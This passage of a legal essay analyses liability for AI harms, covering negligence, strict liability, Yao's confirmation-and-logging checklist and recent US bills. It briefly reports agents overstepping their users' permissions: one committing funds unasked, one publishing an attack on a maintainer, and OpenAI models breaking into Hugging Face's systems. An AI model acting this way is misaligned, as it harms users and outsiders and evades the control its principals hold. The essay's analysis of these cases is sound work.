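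Choi, a law professor, nevertheless thinks that a version of custom may suit AI better than the ordinary reasonableness standard. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established practices of their profession. If a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority one has taken due care, even if the majority strongly disagrees. Choi argues that AI practices are changing too fast, and vary too much between applications, for a court to identify a single reasonable way of working. Long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have failed, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, concedes in a risk framework that there is little agreement on how to measure AI risks.

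Under this standard, AI experts would have to testify about what their field actually does, which would make its practices more public. Courts could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. Choi recommends compiling a list of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

Doctors train for years in a shared body of knowledge and can lose their licences, so their customs have already had some vetting. AI developers have no such system, which weakens the comparison with medicine. A designer sued over the hospital agent might need only an expert witness willing to say that a respectable group of engineers omits human review. Choi also gives a reason the ordinary standard could work. Commercial developers are few and use quite similar methods, so broad agreement on good practice is plausible. The most valuable part of the proposal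 seems to be a list of unacceptable practices, which a court could use under either standard.

Stricter wording would not solve the problem. Some scholars would hold AI developers to the "utmost care" that innkeepers and railways owe their customers. Choi replies that if nobody can say what reasonable care means for AI, nobody can say what would exceed it, and that "utmost care" could become strict liability.

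### Comparing the harm with that of people and other systems

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts judge an AI system by comparing the harm it causes with a weighted average of the harm caused by the people and AI systems that do the same job. The law on automated vehicles uses a related test, which compares the vehicle with a careful human driver.

Suppose human schedulers seriously injure three patients in every 10,000 and scheduling agents injure one. If the benchmark is an average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the work, it is 2.6 injuries per 10,000 when people do 80% of the work and 1.4 when agents do 80%. The standard therefore tightens as AI takes over a task, without any new legislation. A court can also apply it without understanding how the system works inside.

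The hospital agent, with one injury per 10,000 patients, passes easily in both cases, even without the nurse review, which prevents more harm than it costs. A designer can therefore pass a comparative test despite ignoring a cheap improvement, simply because people are worse at the job.

Chance also affects the result when injuries are rare. An agent that truly injures five patients in 10,000 is almost twice as dangerous as the benchmark of 2.6, but in about one year out of eight it would injure two or fewer and seem safer than average. A designer could also improve its figures by giving the agent the easiest cases. Some activities, such as what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, have no comparable group of human workers. The comparison is most useful for established jobs with good accident data, and a poor result should count against a designer more than a good result counts in its favor.

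### Design requirements for agents

A court can also look at how the designer built the system. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) turns a similar idea into a checklist called the Reasonable Agent standard.

Yao starts from cases in which agents did things that their users had never approved. In one, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another, a coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan together, Yao argues that a careful designer would build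 in four things:

- **Confirmation.** Before any step that is irreversible, legally binding, financially significant or likely to affect outsiders, the agent must describe the step and wait for approval.
- **Visible uncertainty.** When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it must show its sources and how confident it is.
- **Regular checks.** During long tasks, the system must verify that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
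- **Secure records.** Whoever controls the logs must keep a tamper-evident record of instructions, actions and approvals.

Some coding agents already ask permission before they edit files or run commands. Yao points out that these prompts guard against technical risks, but it is unclear whether they also appear before an agent makes a large payment or accuses a named person. A single permission request at setup gives little protection if the agent then runs for months. If users make an informed choice to let an agent act alone, some of the blame can shift to them. But according to Yao, permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing and sending defamatory claims.

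The great advantage of the checklist is that a court can verify compliance with it. A judge doesn't need to understand machine learning to determine whether the hospital agent asked a nurse before postponing surgery, because the code, the logs and the screens that staff saw can show it. A court that relies on custom or professional opinion gets much less definite answers.

A designer can still satisfy the list without making anyone safer. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them automatically, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real cases. In the hospital example, the nurse review has to prevent at least 40% of injuries to justify its $2 million cost. If tired nurses click through hundreds of requests and the review prevents only 30%, it saves $1.5 million and fails the Hand formula. The designer's lawyer could then argue that the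 designer never owed the review. A better design asks for approval only when a delay is dangerous, so that nurses pay attention. A court should therefore first check that the feature exists, then examine how often staff rejected the agent's plans.

The company most likely to be sued usually controls the logs, which creates a conflict of interest. Yao would let courts infer that missing or selective records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company disprove the claim. That seems right, because otherwise the easiest defence would be to record very little.

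### How legislatures have written the duty

Legislators have mostly moved from requiring frontier developers to be careful toward requiring them to disclose what they do. Several federal proposals from 2026 would move back toward requiring care.

| Measure | Main obligation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Vetoed |
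| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Enacted |
| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | Prevent foreseeable harm from AI products | Not law |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Meet safety standards set by the government | Discussion draft |

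The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to writing the ordinary negligence standard into an AI statute. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year.

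Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider factors including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that matched its competitors could still lose, as the tug owner did in *The T.J. Hooper*. For violations that caused injury or property damage or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering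 whether they were used in risky settings.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new law. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no general duty of care. The legislature said only, in its opening findings, that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before late amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening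 of the law to industry lobbying.

SB 53 gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for attempts to escape and misses a test, while another promises only to consider appropriate testing and runs none. The first has broken the law, but the second may not have. The law limits this vagueness a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, including the danger that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised specific controls on internal testing, and the company failed to follow them before the Hugging Face incident, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 leaves other legal duties intact, so a claimant could also use the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

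**New York.** The RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the New York act with the California law and a newer one in Illinois as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three relies on a broad release ban like the one in SB 1047.

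**Congress.** Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would go further than any of these state laws. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, and let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. The harms would include financial loss, damaged reputation and psychological anguish, many of which ordinary negligence law covers poorly. In many states, someone who claims a product was badly designed must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The draft would drop that requirement for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which would help claimants who can't say how else to build a large AI model. Blackburn released the text on 18 March 2026 without formally introducing it.

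The September draft came from talks between senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September.

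The reported wording, if it survives, would leave a gap, because a duty to design with a certain goal concerns what the company was trying to do. A company that sincerely tried to prevent catastrophe but did it badly could argue that it had complied. The power to demand proof of reasonable steps would close much of that gap if the final text makes those steps part of the duty.

On 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI, and neither Blackburn's draft nor the September draft was among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require of companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the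 SAFE AI Act would make developers meet government-written standards. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

### Open standards, detailed rules and safe harbours

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for leaving the duty open and letting courts develop it. Legislators can't predict how a technology will change, large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies are slow to update their rules. General principles such as negligence avoid these problems because they were never designed for one technology. Dickinson concludes that new laws on technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

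The argument works well against fixed technical limits. SB 53 defines a frontier model using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing. California's legislators expected this and ordered a yearly review of the definition. The argument is weaker against rules about conduct. A requirement that an agent ask a person before postponing urgent surgery does not depend on how the agent works, so it is unlikely to go out of date soon.

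An open standard also needs court decisions to give it content. Courts have decided few AI cases so far, and other companies learn little from a settlement about what the law requires. Until judges decide more cases, neither the designer of a hospital AI system nor a patient's lawyer can be sure whether reasonable care requires the nurse review. Legislation can supply the missing detail, since courts give so much weight to the breach of a safety statute. Choi adds that compliance with official standards is persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof.

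A safe harbour goes further and makes compliance a complete defence. Companies gain certainty and may adopt precautions they would otherwise dispute. But the list of precautions may stay the same while the risk grows. Suppose a statute protects any hospital that uses a nurse review. The agent then takes on more complicated cases, and without any review it would injure five patients a year. The surgeon review would now prevent $6.25 million of harm for $2 million, but the hospital has no legal reason to pay for it. The outdated safe harbour therefore costs society a net $4.25 million a year.

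SB 53 has a narrow safe harbour that largely avoids this. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer that meets it counts as having met the state's reporting rules. The office must withdraw recognition if the federal standard stops qualifying. Since the protection covers only reporting, it doesn't stop anyone from suing over the harm.

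Presuming that developers who followed the listed precautions took reasonable care is safer than giving them immunity from liability. A claimant could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the list did not address or ignored a cheap further precaution. The presumption should also expire after a few years unless the regulator renews it. SB 1047's "relevant but not conclusive" factors would have given developers less protection, but they rested on the same idea that good practice should count without deciding the case.

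Someone also has to decide which precautions to require. AEI argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), instead calls for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The summer's incidents strengthen the coalition's case, since a framework that a company writes for itself will tend to require what the company already does. But AEI is right that officials know less than developers about the newest models. It would be sensible for regulators to require a few precautions that are easy to verify, such as confirmation before dangerous actions and secure logs, and leave everything else to the general duty of care.

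Even if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, courts would still have to apply the general duty of care under ordinary negligence law to many of the injuries that AI systems cause.

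## Choosing between fault and strict liability for the harm that remains

Even with the nurse review that the Hand formula requires, the hospital's scheduling agent is expected to cause $2.5 million of harm a year. Strict liability would move that loss from the patients to the hospital and the designer.

Fairness is one reason to move the loss from the patients to the provider, since the provider profits from the agent and the patients never chose it. The main economic argument is about how large a service the provider will decide to run.

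### Shavell's comparison of care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). People who create risks decide how carefully to act and how much of the activity to undertake. A driver, for example, chooses how fast and how far to drive. Shavell showed that negligence and strict liability can both lead people to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes them count the remaining harm when they decide how much of the activity to undertake.

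The hospital's costs show why the two rules produce the same care.

| Precautions | Provider's yearly cost under negligence | Provider's yearly cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $5 million |
| Nurse review | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| Nurse and surgeon review | $4 million | $5.25 million |

The nurse review is the cheapest choice in both columns. Under negligence it frees the provider from paying damages, and under strict liability it prevents more harm than it costs. The negligence result assumes that the court sets the standard correctly. If a court wrongly required the surgeon review as well, the provider would buy it, because both reviews together cost $4 million, while the nurse review plus damages would cost $4.5 million. Strict liability avoids that mistake because the court never has to decide how much care was enough.

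The rules differ on activity. Let *s* be the amount of the activity, *x* the spending on care for each unit of it, *h(x)* the expected harm from each unit, and *u(s)* the benefit to whoever carries it on. Society does best when that person maximises

u(s) − s·x − s·h(x)

Under strict liability, the person pays for both the care and the harm, and so maximises exactly this. Under negligence, someone who takes the required care *x\** pays no damages and maximises u(s) − s·x\*. This leaves out the harm, so the person does too much of the activity.

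Suppose the provider gains $2 million a year from the agent after paying the nurses, and the manual system it replaced was slow but hurt nobody. Under negligence the provider keeps the agent. Under strict liability it would pay $2.5 million in damages to earn $2 million, so it ends the service. If nobody else benefits, ending it is right, because the harm exceeds the provider's gain by $500,000 a year.

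Often a provider can shrink a service instead of ending it. Suppose the $2 million comes from four departments with 2,500 patients each.

| Department | Provider's gain | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | $900,000 | $625,000 | $275,000 |
| Orthopedics | $600,000 | $625,000 | −$25,000 |
| General surgery | $350,000 | $625,000 | −$275,000 |
| Eye surgery | $150,000 | $625,000 | −$475,000 |

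The agent would run in all four departments under negligence, but only in heart surgery under strict liability. Heart surgery is the only department where its benefits outweigh its risks.

In theory, a court could find it negligent to use the agent for eye surgery, but courts rarely examine such choices. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store, putting more pedestrians at risk. Few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable on the ground that the view wasn't worth the danger.

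Shavell's result is strongest when the victims are strangers who can't protect themselves. If victims can also prevent accidents by reducing their own activity, no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives, because the side that doesn't bear the loss has too little reason to cut back. Customers who know the risks will pay less for a dangerous product, so the danger costs the seller money even without liability. Surgical patients are close to strangers, since few will know that an agent ranks them. A company like Hugging Face can do more to protect itself, so the argument is somewhat weaker in its case.

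### Benefits to other people

Strict liability charges the provider for all the harm the agent does but doesn't pay the provider for benefits that go to others. Suppose faster scheduling is worth $1 million a year to patients' families and employers, and the provider has no way to charge them. The service now produces $3 million of benefits and $2.5 million of harm a year. Strict liability still ends the service, and society now loses $500,000 a year as a result. Negligence avoids that loss by keeping the service running.

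The answer is less clear when the provider can choose which departments use the agent. If each department accounts for $250,000 of the outside benefit, the agent is worth using in heart surgery and orthopedics but not in the other two, for a net gain of $750,000. Under strict liability, the provider uses it only in heart surgery, for a net gain of $525,000. Under negligence, the provider uses it in all four departments, for a net gain of $500,000. Both rules fall short of the best result by similar amounts, so whether outside benefits justify negligence depends partly on how large they are.

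In a 2018 article, Shavell answered that the government should combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Weil has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for the same purpose. A subsidy of $250,000 per department would lead the provider to choose only heart surgery and orthopedics.

Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy works only if it follows the particular use that creates the benefit. If the government instead paid the provider a flat $1 million for running the agent anywhere, the provider would take the money and still use the agent only in heart surgery. In a hospital, the government could conceivably pay by department. For a general-purpose model, officials would have to estimate the value to third parties of answering one kind of question and refusing another, across thousands of uses, and no legislature is likely to set that up soon. Ramakrishnan has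 the stronger argument on this point.

The benefits of an AI system also include the harm it prevents. At the earlier rate of three serious injuries per 10,000 patients, human schedulers would cause $15 million of harm a year, and switching to the agent would prevent $12.5 million of it. If the hospital had to pay for every injury the agent caused but only for injuries people caused carelessly, it might keep the human schedulers even though they cause more harm. A legislature that imposes strict liability on AI for work that people already do should therefore apply the same rule to people who do that work, or give credit for the injuries the AI system prevents.

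### Abnormally dangerous activities

To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts that follow the Second Restatement, from 1977, weigh six factors. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) has only two conditions, and the activity must meet both:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

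Foreseeability therefore matters under strict liability too. A company could argue that nobody had reason to expect a serious risk from its activity, although a court would look at the activity as a whole and would not need to identify a precaution the company failed to take. As in negligence, liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A laboratory strictly liable for harm from testing a model's hacking skills would not be strictly liable if the model gave someone bad medical advice.

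The hospital agent would probably fail the test. It injures about one patient in 20,000, which may not count as a highly significant risk, and scheduling software is common. Holding its provider strictly liable would require a new statute or another legal doctrine.

The case for frontier AI is stronger, but courts would have to decide how to describe the activity. Using software is very common, while only a few companies train frontier models because it takes so much computing power. In an earlier paper, Weil argued on that basis that frontier development is not in common usage. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as dangerous abilities spread, and cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models within a year and a half. The doctrine would then stop applying just as the danger became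 widespread. In a 2018 article, Shavell called it a mistake to restrict the doctrine to uncommon activities.

The test is also hard to apply to misuse, because it assumes that everyone is being careful and a criminal is not. In 1985 Oregon's highest court refused to hold a handgun maker strictly liable, reasoning that the danger has to be inherent in the activity and cannot come from improper use. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could cite that decision. It would be less useful to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, where the models acted without any criminal's help.

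### Proposals for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat people hurt by frontier AI as it treats people hurt by those activities.

In a July 2026 paper, Weil adds that negligence law can't cover some of the most important failures. A claimant must name a precaution the developer should have taken, and none exists if the model's harmful behavior emerged in training and current science could neither predict nor prevent it. The developer's mistake was to build or release the model at all, and Weil says courts don't examine that decision in negligence cases. Claimants must also prove causation, so if the developer skipped a safety test, they must show that the test would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody can trace how the model came to act as it did.

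*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) starts from AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, concludes that some risk to other people's systems will remain however careful the companies are, which is the traditional reason for strict liability. Labeling AI "ultrahazardous," an older term for "abnormally dangerous," would also spare juries from interpreting cutting-edge research.

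Porcaro admits that the case is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, and the OpenAI breaches mostly involved data. This is a serious obstacle because section 20 requires a risk of physical harm. Porcaro suggests that courts could extend the doctrine, especially when an attack on computers leads to physical damage, or that state legislatures could change the rule.

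Strict liability for hacking tests might also lead companies to run fewer of them, which would be a loss because the tests reveal dangers to everyone. A legislature could avoid most of that loss by requiring the tests. Companies could then reduce their liability only by making the tests safer, not by running fewer.

**The model bill.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a draft that any state legislature could adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published it in July 2026. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous by statute, so courts wouldn't have to apply the test in section 20. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

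- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Businesses and people who only used the model would not be liable under the act, though other laws would still apply to them. Contracts that made customers cover a developer's liability would be void.

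The Future of Life Institute argues in its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. It also expects strict liability to make companies improve their models before release. The first argument is a good reason to relax the burden of proof for smaller accidents too, but the bill wouldn't help their victims, and Hugging Face would gain nothing from it.

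The thresholds could make a developer strictly liable for many separate injuries even if no single event was a catastrophe, because they count deaths and injuries over any 12-month period, across all of the developer's models. If a frontier developer supplied the scheduling agent to 1,000 hospitals and each had one serious injury every two years, there would be 500 injuries a year, and the developer would be strictly liable for $2.5 billion. With 499 injuries, it would owe nothing under the bill, so a developer just below the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute every borderline injury. Counting only linked events, such as injuries from one attack or one faulty update, would fit the bill's stated purpose better.

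The bill's wording also needs revision. A developer that releases a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, is liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. The bill doesn't limit other frontier developers' liability in this way, so it appears more lenient toward releases that the developer can't reverse. The clause on released weights and several exemptions also refer to a "high-capability" model, which the bill never defines.

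### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that strict liability is a poor fit for general-purpose models because people can use them for so many things. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals someone's cryptocurrency. Or suppose it makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would be liable in both cases. Ramakrishnan finds that implausible and expects virtually every court to reject it.

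The same problem arises when a customer modifies a model. In another of the article's examples, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The original developer had no reason to distrust the university. Making the developer pay anyway could discourage it from supplying models for medical work, and it would struggle to insure against every mistake its customers might make.

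Strict liability could also change how a model answers ordinary questions, such as what dose of a common medicine is safe. Most people who ask will benefit from the answer, but the developer collects only a small part of that benefit. If it must pay whenever someone misuses the answer, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified, so its interests match society's more closely. Similar pressures could lead developers to avoid the consumer market and sell only to businesses.

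Proponents can respond by proposing to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. An ability to attack power grids without human help might, but it is less clear whether an ability to find flaws in software would, whether that software is complex or simple. Courts would have to compare the risks with the reasons for releasing the model, as they do in a negligence case. And as attacks become more common, releasing a model with hacking skills may help defenders more than attackers.

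These arguments are strongest against liability for misuse and weaker when an agent harms a stranger by doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. A break-in at Hugging Face doesn't benefit anyone the way information about medicines does. Strict liability for such acts might still make developers too slow to give agents useful freedom, but it would not give them a reason to refuse good questions.

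Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law ignores the decision to build or release a model. Releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claim that they took reasonable precautions.

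So Weil overstates the limits of negligence, but part of the argument holds. The drug in *Lance* was allegedly too dangerous for anyone, whereas the hospital agent is worth using in some departments but not in others. A jury might find it careless to release an agent that does far more harm than good, but is much less likely to work out that the hospital agent should not have been used in eye surgery. Negligence can stop the worst activities, while strict liability can also reduce the scale of activities that are merely overused.

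Ramakrishnan also has an answer on causation. Courts often relax the burden of proof when a defendant's carelessness is clear. For example, if a company failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if a careless act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A claimant who proves that a laboratory skipped an important test could use the same reasoning.

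### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a middle way between fault and strict liability, for failures so blatant that asking the victim for more evidence seems pointless. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without any other evidence of what the company did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

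The idea extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto someone in the street, a jury may infer that the people inside were careless. Anat Lior of Drexel University applied similar reasoning to AI, telling Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without studying the car's data.

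Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

1. The model did something that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person had done it.
2. The model violated a clear expectation about safety that its users or other people had.

In the hospital, putting a patient with an obvious heart emergency behind someone waiting for a routine operation would meet the second definition. Choosing wrongly between two patients with similar symptoms would not, so the harmed patient's family would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. The article draws a similar distinction between a medical chatbot that invents facts and one that offers a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

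The doctrine would make lawsuits cheaper, which matters because expert witnesses may be hard to find. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and independent testers often used to work for those companies or depend on them for access. One objection is that claimants who don't need to investigate will uncover less about what companies did. Ramakrishnan answers that they will still look for evidence, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. Ramakrishnan also argues that it is unfair to make victims pay for investigations to benefit the public.

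The doctrine doesn't fully deal with the remaining harm, because a provider still pays nothing if it convinces the jury it was careful. Juries might seldom be convinced, though. Suppose clear malfunctions cause 60% of the remaining harm and the provider loses all of those cases. It would pay $1.5 million a year and keep running its $2 million service, and patients would bear the other $1 million of losses. Keeping the service running is the right result if other people gain $1 million from it, but not if they gain nothing. The doctrine is easier to defend as a rule about evidence than as a way to control how much AI companies do.

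**Harm without physical damage.** Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. In one of the article's examples, which is close to the Hugging Face incident, a model repeatedly gets into a company's database without destroying anything, and the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. Tort law offers no remedy for that now, so a court would have to borrow from the federal computer crime statute to create a duty. To help Hugging Face, the duty would have to cover internal testing as well as release.

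### What courts and Congress may do

Ryan Calo predicts that judges who see AI as socially useful won't impose strict liability, and the doctrine supports him fairly well. The Restatement (Third) dropped social value from its test for strict liability, but courts that follow the older version can still consider it. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Calo told Axios that these negligence claims can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

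According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Eastland describes the Trump administration's preference for existing liability law, which in practice therefore mostly means negligence. Strict liability for AI would probably require legislation, and several proposals in Congress would move partway toward it.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what | Latest stage |
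|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create both civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Federal computer crime law requires intent, and the bill addresses the gap this leaves, which the Hugging Face incident exposed. Strict liability in tort only makes a careful company pay for an accident, but a criminal conviction also condemns it, so such a bill should require at least recklessness before anyone faces prosecution.

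Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same aim. Either negligence or strict liability could serve that aim. Congress could help third parties by extending the duty of care to financial losses, by presuming carelessness after a malfunction, or by imposing liability regardless of carelessness. In the hospital example, only the last of these would reliably make a careful provider count the remaining $2.5 million.

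The SAFE AI Act has gone further and has support from both parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. The outline promised civil penalties for violations, but these normally go to the government. The December draft's clause on models' unintended actions, which Hashim and colleagues describe, therefore matters more to victims.

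If the clause requires no proof of carelessness, it would impose strict liability in the cases where Ramakrishnan's objections are weakest. It would cover Hugging Face, and also a patient whom the scheduling agent wrongly moved down the list, since the patient never used the agent. The family of a ChatGPT user would probably still have to rely on ordinary tort law, because the user was not a third party.

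The clause's scope depends on whose intentions count. If an action is unintended whenever the developer didn't want it, the clause would also cover attacks that criminals carry out using a model, which would bring back all the problems of strict liability for misuse. The final text could avoid this by covering only actions that neither the developer nor the user intended. It should also state whether a developer that took reasonable care is still liable, because otherwise courts would have to decide this case by case.

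## Deciding whether "nobody could have known" is a defence

A law that makes companies pay for harm even when they were careful can still excuse them if nobody could have discovered the danger in time. Europe calls this the development-risk defence, and the United States calls it the state-of-the-art defence. A negligence claim already fails if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But claimants in product liability often don't have to show carelessness, so courts and legislators must decide whether to allow the defence, and New Jersey's highest court ruled both for and against allowing it within about two years.

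### Beshada and Feldman

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, sick workers and the families of workers who had died sued the makers of asbestos products, alleging that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust. A federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court struck out the manufacturers' defence even though it assumed they were right about the history.

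The court treated the manufacturer as if it had known about the danger when it sold the product, and then asked whether a sensible company would have sold it that way. A warning would have cost almost nothing, so asbestos without one was not reasonably safe. The court said it was deciding whether the companies or their victims should bear the loss, not blaming the companies for failing to do the impossible.

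The manufacturers objected that nobody can price an unknown hazard, so insurers would just raise premiums for everyone. The court partly agreed, but preferred higher premiums to leaving the loss with the victims. It also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year. Its best argument was that what scientists know about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on research, so a company that must pay for undiscovered hazards has more reason to look for them.

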